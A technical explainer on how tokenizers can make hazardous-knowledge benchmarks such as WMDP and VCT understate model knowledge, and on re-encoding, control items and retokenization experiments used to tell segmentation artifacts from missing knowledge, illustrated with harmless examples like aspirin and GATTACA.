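# Re-encoding test items to separate tokenization effects from missing knowledge in hazardous-knowledge benchmarks

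## What hazardous-knowledge scores measure and how tokenization can distort them

A hazardous-knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity that researchers use to estimate how much a language model could help someone cause harm. Developers publish the scores in their safety reports, where a low score counts as some reassurance. Reading a low score this way assumes that a model that answers wrongly lacks the knowledge. That is usually a fair assumption for questions in ordinary prose, but less so for questions that contain a molecule in chemical notation, a DNA sequence or a long technical name. Most language models do not read such strings letter by letter. A program called a tokenizer first cuts all text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often parts of words, that the model reads as single units. If the tokenizer cuts a string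 awkwardly, the model may get the question wrong even though it knows the answer.

An evaluator can look for such errors by re-encoding items, which means writing them in a second surface form, such as by putting spaces inside a sequence or replacing a molecule's notation with its name. The question and correct answer stay the same, and the evaluator compares the model's accuracy on the two forms. This comparison is easy to run, but interpreting it takes some knowledge of what questions the benchmarks contain and how a tokenizer works.

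### What the tests ask and what developers conclude

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Because publishing a list of dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, the questions instead cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. The cybersecurity part also requires models to interpret program code and network packets.

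The number of questions in WMDP depends on the version. One version of Li and colleagues' paper, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes 4,157 questions, while the published abstract gives 3,668, as does Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-to-run implementation. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,273 of the 3,668 concern biology and 408 chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity.

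Li and colleagues claim more for a low score than for a high one. A model with a low score, they argue, probably lacks the knowledge that a malicious user would need from it. A model with a high score may still be safe, since it may know the separate facts and be unable to combine them into the steps that a weapon requires. Tokenization threatens the claim about low scores. In support of their proxy, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive, and found accuracy similar to that on the public questions, both before and after a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. This is decent evidence that the public questions track the private ones. It cannot exclude a tokenization problem, because strings of the same kind in both sets would pull both scores down together. (Scores can also err upward: blind guessing earns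 25 percent on average, and some items may give their answers away through the wording of the options.)

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot virology experiments. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its first open-weight model, describes the current release as having 279 questions, 107 of them text-only, each with four to ten statements. The model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one, with no partial credit. Experts scored 21.1 percent on the text-only questions, and Beam scored 52 percent. Under this scoring rule, misreading a single name can make the whole answer wrong. If a question has six statements and a model judges each one correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). If the model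 can't read a name in one statement and has to guess at random whether that statement is correct, the figure falls to 39 percent.

LAB-Bench was developed for research automation, not to assess misuse. Rodriques (2024), in *LAB-Bench*, announced it as 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories that test the tasks of a working biologist. One category, SeqQA, asks models to manipulate biological sequences, which makes it the most exposed of the three tests to how a tokenizer splits a string. In the original evaluation, human participants could use software tools but the models could not, which affects how to interpret the models' errors. Biosecurity researchers have since adopted the benchmark. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used it alongside VCT to measure how much language models help people without biological training.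 On VCT, novices scored 5.1 percent with only the internet and 27.7 percent with language models, while experts scored 22.2 percent.

Developers use such results as one input to a release decision. Krishna and colleagues report that Amazon's Nova Premier answered 84 percent of the WMDP biology questions and 66 percent of the chemistry questions. They combined these figures with protocol tests, expert questioning and outside review, and concluded that the model was safe to release. Reflection AI relied more heavily on the chemistry questions. Beam scored 62.4 percent, among models that ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 percent, which the company described as "limited WMDP-related capabilities". The company then used the score, together with a third-party evaluation and an argument about real-world barriers to misuse, in reaching a rating of "Limited" for chemical weapons. The inference drawn from a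 virology test can be quite specific. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, offers sample wording in which a developer calls a troubleshooting test "a good proxy for PhD-level advice on specialized lab techniques".

A "Limited" rating from Reflection AI means that a model does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. But models from different developers usually have different tokenizers, so a string may be harder for one model than for another of equal overall ability. Specialists in educational testing call this differential item functioning. Evaluators already correct for surface problems they notice. The VCT instructions show the answer format with a dollar sign before the word for the chosen letters, and some models copied the sign into their answers, so the scoring program treated valid answers as missing. Reflection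 AI removed the sign before scoring to avoid underestimating capability. A tokenizer that awkwardly splits the string for a molecule in a question could cause the same kind of underestimate, which would be much harder to notice.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the algorithm builds a vocabulary by splitting a large body of text into bytes (in plain English, one byte per character), then repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token and adding it to the vocabulary. To tokenize a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

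A toy example shows how this affects a chemical name. Suppose the training text contains the word *the* six times, *then* three times and *hen* twice. The pair *h+e* occurs 11 times, *t+h* 9 times and *e+n* 5 times, so the first merge produces *he*. After a recount, *t+he* is the most frequent pair, with 9 occurrences, so the second merge produces *the*. The most frequent pair is then *the+n*, with 3, so the third merge produces *then*, and training stops.

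This tokenizer also splits *ethene*, the name of a simple gas that ripens fruit, in a way that doesn't match its chemical parts. The word starts as six letters. The first merge turns it into e | t | he | n | e, the second into e | the | n | e, and the third into e | then | e. A chemist would divide the name into *eth*, for two carbon atoms, and *ene*, for the double bond between them, but the token *then* combines letters from both parts.

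Another developer might train on text with more chemistry, where *propene* and *butene* appear four times each, *ethane* three times, *ethyl* twice and *thiol* once. The first four merges are then *ne* (11 occurrences), *ene* (8), *th* (6) and *eth* (5), and *ethene* is split into eth | ene. Both tokenizers follow the algorithm correctly, but they split the same word differently because they were trained on different text. The number of merges also affects the split. Beam's vocabulary, for comparison, has about 152,000 tokens.

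Real vocabularies of that size hold most common English words whole, because their letter pairs appear so often in the training text. A rare chemical name or a DNA sequence seldom appears often enough to get its own token, so the tokenizer builds it from fragments that were frequent for other reasons. In prose, each word usually starts a new token, because tokens in byte-pair encoding normally do not cross spaces. A sequence of 200 DNA letters has no spaces, and nothing in the procedure aligns the token boundaries with the three-letter groups that code for amino acids.

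Developers also add their own rules, which apply before the merges. Meta's Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 | 000 | 0, whereas a person would group from the right and write 1,000,000. The tokenizer produces 100 | 000 | 0 by default, which makes it the canonical tokenization of the number. Any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells the same text is a non-canonical tokenization.

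Zheng and colleagues used this case to show that segmentation alone can lower a model's accuracy. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 additions and subtractions with ten-digit numbers. The model got 36.5 percent right with the default grouping and 70.2 percent when the digits in the same problems were grouped from the right. Arithmetic is unusually sensitive to segmentation, however, because column addition depends on the position of each digit. When the same researchers segmented the text of 20 general benchmarks at random, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 kept on average 93.4 percent of its normal performance, and the weakest of their three models kept 73.1 percent. Models can evidently process many unusual segmentations, and the stronger models in the study did so better. A large effect on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark is therefore plausible mainly for items that depend on the exact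 characters of a string.

### Reading, recalling and working out

Answering an item can be split into three steps. The model has to read the string, recall the relevant fact, and work out the answer from the two. The table applies these steps to two harmless, made-up questions. The first shows aspirin in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of letters and symbols. The second asks for the reverse complement of a short piece of DNA, meaning the opposite strand read in its own direction.

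| Step | Which enzyme does CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O block? | What is the reverse complement of GATTACA? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the string | Recover the atoms and bonds, and recognize aspirin | Recover the seven letters in order |
| Recalling the fact | Aspirin blocks cyclooxygenase | A pairs with T, and C pairs with G |
| Working out the answer | Find the option that names this enzyme | Replace each letter with its partner and reverse the order: TGTAATC |

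A segmentation artifact is an error caused by how the tokenizer split the text, in a model that has the knowledge the item tests. In the aspirin question, such a model has learned what aspirin does but fails to identify the string as aspirin. Missing domain knowledge is the absence of the tested fact or skill, however the item is written. A model with this gap would also fail if the question used the word "aspirin".

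A model can also answer incorrectly for reasons other than tokenization or missing knowledge. It may read the string correctly and know the fact but make a mistake in the last step, or it may refuse to answer, which Reflection AI's scoring of VCT counts as incorrect. Whether an error counts as a tokenization artifact can also depend on the purpose of the test. In the DNA question, handling the letters accurately is arguably part of the skill. A model that fails on GATTACA in its default segmentation knows the pairing rule, but a user who pastes in an ordinary sequence will still get a wrong answer. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether the test is meant to measure what the model has learned or how it performs on text as people normally type it. For safety, what the model has learned usually matters more, since a determined user can retype the input.

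In a four-option test, the worst case under simple assumptions is a model that knows an item but has to guess blindly because a tokenization artifact keeps it from reading the string. Its expected accuracy on that item drops from 100 to 25 percent. If a share *r* of the items carries such strings, the total score can fall by at most 0.75*r*. For illustration, if 60 of the 408 WMDP chemistry questions did, the maximum drop would be 11 percentage points. A milder artifact that lowered accuracy on those questions from 80 to 50 percent would reduce the total score by 4.4 points. The gap between Beam and the highest-scoring model in its comparison is 15.8 points. On these numbers, segmentation could reorder models with similar scores but would be unlikely to explain the whole gap between the best and the worst.

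### What re-encoding can reveal

If re-encoding makes a string easier to read and changes nothing else, any gain in accuracy must come from the first of the three steps, so the model already had the knowledge. If accuracy doesn't change, missing knowledge becomes the likelier explanation, though the new form may be just as hard to read as the old one. A single item is weak evidence either way, because a model that guesses independently on both forms of a four-option question will be wrong on the first and right on the second about 19 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.25). The comparison therefore needs to average over many items.

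Every way of re-encoding an item changes something besides its tokenization. Putting spaces between the letters of a sequence makes the input longer and gives it a format that the model has rarely seen. Replacing a SMILES string with the molecule's name affects recall as well as reading, because the training text probably mentioned the drug's effects next to its name far more often than next to its notation. A plain-language description can complete part of the task that the item was meant to test. Even changing only where the text is split into tokens, as Zheng and colleagues did, gives the model token sequences that it did not see in training. Some of these side effects lower accuracy and could hide a tokenization artifact, while others raise it and could be mistaken for one. An evaluator therefore needs control items, which are comparable questions in ordinary prose, to measure how the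 re-encoding itself affects accuracy.

There is little direct evidence on hazardous-knowledge benchmarks, and apparently no published study has tested models on several surface forms of WMDP, VCT or a similar test with the full set of controls. The 20 benchmarks of Zheng and colleagues cover general knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics, and their models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than Beam's 501 billion. Most other evidence for the method also comes from harmless chemistry, biology and arithmetic. It can show that segmentation artifacts exist and which strings tend to produce them, but their effect on a hazardous-knowledge score has not been measured.

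## Finding the items that tokenization could affect

Before running any model, an evaluator can separate a benchmark's at-risk items, which contain a string whose segmentation could plausibly affect the answer, from the questions that could serve as controls. Sorting first is important because an evaluator who picked at-risk items from a model's wrong answers would collect many unlucky guesses, some of which would become correct on a second attempt regardless of surface form. Sorting requires only the question text and a tokenizer, which runs on an ordinary computer without the model.

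### Which strings to look for

| String type | Harmless example | Units that carry meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule notation | Cc1ccccc1 (toluene, a paint solvent) | Atoms, bonds and ring markers |
| Systematic chemical name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid (aspirin) | Name parts such as *acetyl* and *ic acid* |
| DNA or protein sequence | ATGGCCAAATAA | Single letters, or groups of three in coding DNA |
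| Gene or strain identifier | *lacZ*; *E. coli* K-12 | The whole identifier |
| Long number | 1000000 | Digits and their place values |
| Code | A short Python loop | Keywords, operators and indentation |

Software can find most of these strings. RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, recognizes valid SMILES, and a simple pattern search finds long runs of digits or of the letters A, C, G and T. A person still has to check the results, because the word NO, for example, is also valid SMILES (for hydroxylamine). The sorting then takes four steps:

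1. Mark every question that contains one of these strings, including in its answer options.
2. Decide whether a model has to read the string to answer. A question about the main use of "toluene (Cc1ccccc1)" does not require this, because it also gives the name.
3. Run the tokenizer of each model on the strings that matter and record the measures described below.
4. Put the questions that depend on such a string in the at-risk group, and those without any such string in a pool of possible control items. Set the rest aside.

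The second step requires judgement, so two people should do it independently and without seeing any model's answers. The third step can give different results for different models. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) documents that the Llama 3.2 tokenizer groups digits in threes, whereas Qwen 3's makes every digit a separate token. Tokenizers also handle code differently. GPT-2's keeps each space as its own token, but the one for multilingual BERT, an older language model, collapses a run of spaces into one, which destroys indentation. To compare models on the same questions, the evaluator should keep one at-risk list for all of them and record the measures separately for each model.

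### Measuring the cuts

The simplest measure is characters per token, the length of a string divided by its number of tokens. A low value means that the tokenizer has broken the string into small fragments. *The Tokenization Bottleneck* (Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3's tokenizer splits toluene into Cc | 1 | cc | ccc | 1, which is nine characters in five tokens, or 1.8 characters per token. The value depends on the notation as well as the molecule. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, a 2026 study of nine notations, found that the Qwen 3 tokenizer used a median of 28 tokens for a molecule in standard SMILES and 101 in SELFIES, another line notation.

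The evaluator also needs a list of meaningful units to measure whether the cuts fall between them. For systematic names, *C5T5* (2021) took its units from the token list of OPSIN, an open-source program that parses chemical names. One of these tokens is "ic acid", which marks a carboxylic acid. Chemical notations need more care. *Chem42* (2025) gives the example of a character-level tokenizer that splits Br, the symbol for bromine, into B and r. In SMILES, Sc normally means a sulfur bonded to a carbon, but inside square brackets it means scandium. According to *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models* (2024), this ambiguity occurs over half a million times in PubChem, a public database of compounds.

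Once the units are listed, the evaluator can calculate what share of the tokenizer's cuts fall on a boundary between units and what share of those boundaries have a cut. Both are necessary because a tokenizer that cuts after every character cuts at every boundary but also makes many cuts elsewhere.

The third measure, from Heidenreich's *Where to Cut, How Deep* (2026), compares two tokenizers on the same string. It divides the number of positions where both cut by the number where at least one does. The result is 1 if the segmentations are identical and 0 if they share no cuts. It is 0 for the two toy tokenizers in the previous section, which split *ethene* into e | then | e and eth | ene.

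The table below applies all three measures to toluene and a made-up 12-letter DNA sequence. The tokenizer of ByT5, an open model, treats each byte as a token, so each character here is one token. The tokenizer of Carbon, an open model for DNA, cuts sequences into six-letter blocks (Li and von Werra, 2025, *Tokenization with Character Resolution*). The units are the two chemical groups in toluene (a methyl group, C, and a ring, c1ccccc1) and the three-letter codons in the DNA.

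| String | Tokenizer | Segmentation | Characters per token | Cuts on a unit boundary | Unit boundaries with a cut | Agreement between the two tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cc1ccccc1 | Llama 3 | Cc, 1, cc, ccc, 1 | 1.8 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Cc1ccccc1 | ByT5 | Nine single characters | 1.0 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 1 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| ATGGCCAAATAA | ByT5 | Twelve single letters | 1.0 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 3 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
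| ATGGCCAAATAA | Carbon | ATGGCC, AAATAA | 6.0 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

Llama 3's tokenizer splits no atom in toluene, but its first token joins the methyl carbon to a carbon of the ring. This could matter for a question about the molecule's groups, but probably less for one about its elements. Carbon's tokenizer makes its single cut between two codons only because the sequence happens to start with a complete codon. If one letter is added at the front, the same rule splits the codon GCC. The relevant units also depend on the question. For a reverse complement, they are single letters, so ByT5's segmentation is ideal.

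General-purpose tokenizers cut DNA less regularly than either of these. In *Can linguists better understand DNA?*, Wang (2024) found that GPT-2's tokenizer averages about 1.92 characters per token on DNA. At that ratio, 50 letters of DNA become about 26 tokens, compared with about 11 for 50 characters of English, and the 12-letter sequence in the table would become about six. The ratio is rough, since Wang's figures for longer sequences, 1,336 letters and 982 tokens, imply only about 1.4. Changing a single letter can also move the cuts, as *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Unravel the Mystery of Life*, a 2025 review, describes for proteins. For example, if a vocabulary contains the four single DNA letters plus GATT and ACA, and the tokenizer always takes the longest match, GATTACA becomes two tokens but GATCACA becomes five.

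Li and von Werra describe another difficulty for models trained on DNA with byte-pair encoding. If the correct next token is GGC and the model predicts GG, both letters are right, but the prediction still counts as wrong during training. In their experiments, small models recovered DNA sequences better with fixed-length blocks than with byte-pair encoding. This suggests that irregular cuts make DNA harder to learn, although the effect may differ for a general chatbot, which learns mostly from prose.

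### When the tokenizer is closed

A developer has its own model's tokenizer, but an outside evaluator may not. Uzan and Pinter (2026) could include GPT-4o in *CharBench* because OpenAI publishes its tokenizer, but they left out other proprietary models for lack of access.

Many commercial services report how many tokens a request contained, so an evaluator can send a short, harmless sentence with and without the string and compare the counts. The difference is roughly the number of tokens in the string, since characters at its edges may merge with the surrounding text. This also gives the approximate number of characters per token, but it doesn't show where the tokenizer splits the string.

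To estimate where a model's tokenizer cuts a string, the evaluator can run several open tokenizers as stand-ins. This works better the more similar the tokenizers are. Heidenreich trained tokenizers on SMILES with byte-pair encoding and with Unigram, the main alternative method, under 22 matched conditions. At most 16 percent of the pieces that the two methods learned appeared in both vocabularies, and Unigram produced 29 to 41 percent more tokens per molecule. Yet on 80 to 99 percent of the molecules, Unigram also cut everywhere that byte-pair encoding did. The stand-ins may therefore get many of the cuts right even if they get the number of tokens wrong. However, Heidenreich's tokenizers had small vocabularies learned only from molecules, and general-purpose tokenizers could agree less. If the stand-ins disagree about a string, the evaluator should sort the question by its string type alone.

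### Whether the measures predict errors

CharBench tests whether models can handle the individual letters of a word. Uzan and Pinter took 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a general text collection and asked seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, questions about them. They correlated the correctness of each answer with properties of the string and its segmentation. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect linear decrease in correctness as the property increases.

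In the counting tasks, the models counted how often a letter occurs in a string (77 percent correct on average) or how many different letters the string contains (48 percent). Accuracy hardly correlated with the number of tokens (−0.05 and −0.14 on average). It correlated more strongly with the length of the string (−0.21 and −0.38) and with the correct count (−0.31 and −0.23).

The position tasks were harder. Models found the first occurrence of a letter 44 percent of the time and the last 32 percent of the time. The number of tokens was again almost uncorrelated with correctness (0.00 and −0.04), but accuracy fell as the token that contained the letter got longer. For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, this token's length was the strongest predictor, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.26. Even so, a correlation of −0.26 accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in correctness,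 and for several other models the letter's position in the string was a better predictor.

These results complicate the use of characters per token, because long tokens hurt performance in CharBench, whereas the usual worry is that tokens are too short. Kalamkar and colleagues found that longer tokens helped on one chemistry task and hurt on another. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 further on chemistry text, once with its original vocabulary and once with about 17,800 added tokens, most of them pieces of SMILES. The added tokens reduced the median molecule from 41 tokens to 10. Exact predictions of reaction products rose from 201 to 2,507 out of 4,062, but correct conversions from SMILES to a molecular formula fell from 357 to 77 out of 2,993. Conversions may have suffered because a formula requires counting individual atoms, which larger tokens conceal.

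TokSuite isolates the effect of the tokenizer better than a comparison of existing models can. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, starting values and collection of training text. Only the tokenizers differed, with vocabularies from 259 to about 256,000 tokens. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, so models with longer tokens trained on more text, but a check on four models trained on equal amounts of text gave similar results. The researchers then wrote simple questions that most of the models could answer and rewrote them in ways that change the tokenization.

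The reported drops in accuracy are relative, so a drop of 0.28 takes a model from 75 percent to 54 percent. The average drop was 0.28 for scientific notation and diagrams, 0.22 for mathematical formatting and 0.53 for decorative Unicode characters. These averages do not measure the effect of tokenization alone, because drawing a molecule in keyboard characters also presents it in a less familiar form. The differences between models are more informative, since all 14 were trained on the same collection. On scientific notation the drop ranged from 0.10 to 0.43, although this part of the test started from only 44 questions.

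Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between performance on their benchmark and the usual tokenizer measures, such as tokens per word. For example, the BLOOM and Tekken tokenizers use almost the same number of tokens per English word (1.31 and 1.35), but accuracy on scientific notation dropped by 0.11 with BLOOM and 0.43 with Tekken. They measured tokens per word on ordinary sentences, and measuring it on the scientific strings themselves might explain the drops better. Model size made little difference in a separate comparison, where the average drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 0.22 at seven billion.

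Neither study used hazardous-knowledge questions, and both tested models well behind current ones. On this evidence, whether the answer depends on reading the string is a better criterion for classifying an item as at-risk than a high token count, which is not enough by itself. For questions about a particular position in a sequence, the length of the token at that position is also worth recording.

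### The case of ChemSafetyBench

Han, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ChemSafetyBench*, asked models including GPT-4o yes-or-no questions about the properties and handling of hazardous chemicals. The models scored little better than random guessing, and Han and colleagues suggested that tokenization and missing knowledge were the causes. To examine tokenization, they ran the substance names through several models' tokenizers. The tokens averaged only four to six characters, which they took as a sign that the names lost their chemical structure when split.

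But the figure is about the same for ordinary English, which models read without difficulty. Wang measured an average of about 4.5 characters per token for GPT-2's tokenizer on English text. The names do look more fragmented when measured in tokens per word. A 25-letter name at five characters per token takes five tokens, whereas GPT-4o's tokenizer averages 1.24 tokens per English word, according to Altıntaş and colleagues. *ChEmbed*, a 2025 study of chemical literature search, likewise describes a standard BERT tokenizer as fragmenting systematic names excessively.

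Even this higher count is not enough to determine what causes the errors. It doesn't show where the cuts fall. For example, *eth | ene* and *ethe | ne* both have two tokens, but only the first follows the parts of the name. Rare names also tend to have more tokens, and models have had less opportunity to learn about rare substances, so fragmentation and missing knowledge would occur together even if fragmentation did no harm.

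Models can sometimes succeed despite awkward tokenization. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), o3-mini had to write systematic names for molecules given in SMILES. On one set of molecules, it succeeded on about 33 percent at its low reasoning setting and about 80 percent at the medium and high settings. The tokenizer cuts the input the same way at every setting, so the cuts alone did not determine success. They may still have contributed to the failures at the low setting, if o3-mini used the extra reasoning at the higher settings to work out the structure piece by piece.

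The evidence for missing knowledge comes from a test in which Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o access to Google Search and Wikipedia on a small sample of the property questions. Accuracy and precision improved, though the model more often failed to finish within the allowed number of turns. This is somewhat better evidence than the token count, since a model that can search for a name and use the results has evidently read the name well enough to do so. But a web page may also give a more familiar name for the same substance, which would remove a reading problem while supplying the fact. Han and colleagues also tested the models after replacing the common names with less familiar scientific ones. That swap changes both how familiar the name is likely to be to a model and how the tokenizer splits it. They had no control items to measure the effect of the swap itself, so the comparison cannot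 separate the two causes.

### Matching the control items

Good control items resemble the at-risk items in subject, length and difficulty. To match the subject, the evaluator should choose a similar kind of question from the same part of the benchmark. The earlier question about the enzyme that aspirin blocks, with aspirin written in SMILES, could be paired with "Which enzyme breaks down the sugar in milk?", since both require one fact about an enzyme. The answer format should also match, including the number of options.

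Length is best matched in characters or words. Matching on tokens would pair a short question containing a string split into many tokens with a much longer prose question, so the tokenization being studied would influence the choice of controls.

Difficulty is harder to match. Matching on the tested model's own accuracy on the original questions can mislead, because segmentation artifacts may already have lowered its accuracy on the at-risk items. For example, if artifacts reduce accuracy on those items from 80 percent to 50 percent, controls with 50 percent accuracy would be questions on which the model has much less knowledge, and re-encoding might affect accuracy on them differently for that reason alone.

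Human results avoid this problem, provided that the people tested did not struggle with the notation. If the benchmark does not publish results for each question, two specialists can rate the difficulty, with molecules shown as drawings or common names. The controls should also cover a range of difficulty, because scores can barely rise on questions that a model almost always gets right, or fall on those it answers at chance.

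Each control must also contain text that the planned re-encoding can change. If the evaluator plans to put spaces inside DNA sequences, for example, the control needs an ordinary word or phrase of similar length that can be spaced the same way. Where close matches are scarce, several approximate controls for each at-risk item are better than one poor match. The evaluator should compare the average length and rated difficulty of the two groups and finalize both lists before looking at any model's answers.

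## Changing the segmentation without changing the text

The cleanest way to test for a segmentation artifact is to give the model a non-canonical tokenization of the item without changing its text. Jain, Day and Can (2026) call this retokenization in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*. They prefer it to other ways of changing a prompt because they can attribute any change in the answer to segmentation, whereas a typo or a paraphrase also alters the words.

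The method requires access to the model's token input. A language model receives a list of numbers, one for each token, and an evaluator can write that list directly for an open-weight model. Most commercial services accept only text, which they split into tokens in the default way, so outside evaluators of those closed models have to change the visible text instead, for example by inserting spaces.

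The control can also fail unnoticed. If the evaluation software converts the new tokens back to text before calling the model, the tokenizer restores the canonical segmentation and the two conditions become identical. The evaluator should log the token IDs the model receives and check that they decode to exactly the original text.

### Generating another segmentation

Random segmentation splits the canonical tokens into smaller tokens from the same vocabulary. The first toy tokenizer from the opening section illustrates how the algorithm of Zheng and colleagues does this. The tokenizer's vocabulary contains the single letters plus *he*, *the* and *then*, and it cuts *ethene* into e | then | e. Only the middle token can be split, and the vocabulary allows four ways to spell it: then, the | n, t | he | n, and t | h | e | n.

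A program that picked the first piece from *t*, *the* and *then* with equal probability would produce *the* and *then* segmentations a third of the time each, but each of the two segmentations that start with *t* only a sixth of the time. To avoid this bias, the algorithm counts the complete segmentations that start with each piece (two for *t* and one each for the others) and weights its choice by these counts. It picks *t* with probability 2/4 and then *h* or *he* with probability 1/2 each, so all four segmentations have a probability of 1/4. It repeats this for every token in the text.

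Jain and colleagues add a rate, which is the probability that a given token goes through this procedure. At 0 the text keeps its canonical segmentation, and at 1 every token is processed. They apply the procedure only to the task text, not to the special tokens that mark conversation turns, because changing those could lower the model's performance for reasons unrelated to the question. BPE-dropout, an older technique, produces a similar range of segmentations by rerunning the tokenizer's merges and skipping each one with a chosen probability.

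Character-level segmentation is deterministic. Every character becomes its own token, so GATTACA always becomes seven tokens. For plain English text, this is the finest segmentation possible.

Splitting tokens can add cuts but not remove them, so it can't produce some useful segmentations. For example, Llama 3.1's tokenizer cuts 8492079913 into 849 | 207 | 991 | 3, while grouping digits from the right gives 8 | 492 | 079 | 913. Splitting can't turn the first into the second, because 492 spans the cut between 849 and 207. An evaluator who wants a particular segmentation can write it out by hand if the vocabulary contains every piece.

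### How much accuracy models lose

For each of the three instruction-tuned models that Zheng and colleagues tested, the table shows accuracy on 500 questions from MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge in many academic subjects, and the average share of default accuracy that the model kept across all 20 benchmarks.

| Model | MMLU, default (%) | MMLU, random (points) | MMLU, characters (points) | Average kept, random (%) | Average kept, characters (%) |
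|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7 | −3.7 | −7.3 | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | −11.6 | −24.0 | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.5 | −16.3 | −29.1 | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The averages overstate the models' robustness on multiple-choice tests because they include the points expected from guessing. With character-level segmentation, OLMo 2 scored 30.4 percent on MMLU, which is 51 percent of its default score but only 16 percent of its margin over guessing (5.4 of 34.5 points). Qwen 2.5 kept 84 percent of its margin. Guessing also yields about 25 percent on WMDP, so an evaluator should check how close a re-segmented score is to that level before interpreting it.

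Zheng and colleagues also used BPE-dropout to produce segmentations of different fineness. They measured each by its length ratio, the number of tokens in the new segmentation divided by the number in the canonical segmentation. Accuracy generally fell as the ratio rose, and the correlation was statistically significant when they averaged across tasks (p = 0.003).

The same re-segmentation disturbs a prose control much more than a molecule, which complicates comparisons between at-risk items and controls. At character level, the length ratio is roughly 4.5 for English prose but 1.8 for toluene with Llama 3's tokenizer. The evaluator should therefore match the length ratios, for example by using a lower splitting rate on the controls.

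### Newer models and other languages

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test on six tasks in 27 languages. With random segmentation, the average relative loss in accuracy across languages and tasks was 23.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3 8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma 3 12B. With character-level segmentation, the losses were 41.0, 16.1 and 20.9 percent, respectively.

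On school science questions, segmentations with at most 5 percent more tokens than the default barely changed accuracy in English (88.0 to 87.9 percent), but lowered it from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian and from 45.6 to 41.1 percent in Basque. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that accuracy depends on the position of the cuts as well as the length of the input. They also found that accuracy tends to fall more in languages that the tokenizer breaks into more pieces. General-purpose vocabularies also cover chemical notation poorly, so results from English prose may understate how much accuracy falls when a molecule's notation is re-cut.

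Re-segmentation can change little when the default tokenizer already cuts text nearly into single characters, as Qwen3's does with Telugu. Qwen3 scored 42.7 percent on Telugu by default, 41.0 percent with random segmentation and 42.0 percent at character level. Gemma 3 has many more ways to segment Telugu, and its score fell from 44.8 percent by default to 40.3 percent with random segmentation and 36.0 percent at character level. A flat result from this control would therefore mean very little for text that is already split almost into characters.

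Larger models in the same family lost somewhat less. On grade-school mathematics, the relative loss from random segmentation fell from 21.1 percent for Qwen3 4B to 16.2 percent for Qwen3 14B. Across families, though, size predicts the loss poorly. Jain and colleagues found that stronger models mostly stay stronger on programming problems with re-cut prompts, but the gap between original and re-cut prompts was smallest for Qwen3 8B and substantially larger for Gemma, for which they list a 27-billion-parameter model. *Say Anything but This* (2026) traces some reasoning failures in open models to the existence of several token sequences that spell the same string, and finds that these failures persist as models grow. None of these experiments used hazardous-knowledge questions or a model close to Beam in size, so we can only guess how much a frontier model would lose.

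An evaluator can reduce the loss of accuracy by first showing the model examples that are also randomly split. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama ten solved examples before each question. When the examples had canonical segmentation, heavy random splitting of the question lowered accuracy on easy science questions from 78.2 to 73.8 percent. When the examples were split too, accuracy fell only from 77.6 to 76.0 percent. Fine-tuning on varied segmentations helped more, but it changes the model under test, which defeats the purpose of a safety evaluation.

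### Why models can read unusual segmentations at all

Zheng and colleagues found that only models tuned to follow instructions wrote sensible answers to character-level prompts. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, which were trained only to continue text, produced garbled output in which at most 32 percent of the words appeared on a list of 10,000 common English words.

Yet the base model could evidently make out the words in its input. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B single words cut into letters and asked it to repeat them, correcting any typos, the base version succeeded 90.8 percent of the time and the tuned version 92.0 percent. Both scored near chance at telling a correctly spelled word cut into letters from a real misspelling (48.2 and 55.8 percent, with two options). Plausibly, both versions process unusual cuts as spelling errors. The base model then continues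 in the same style, while the tuned model gives a normal reply.

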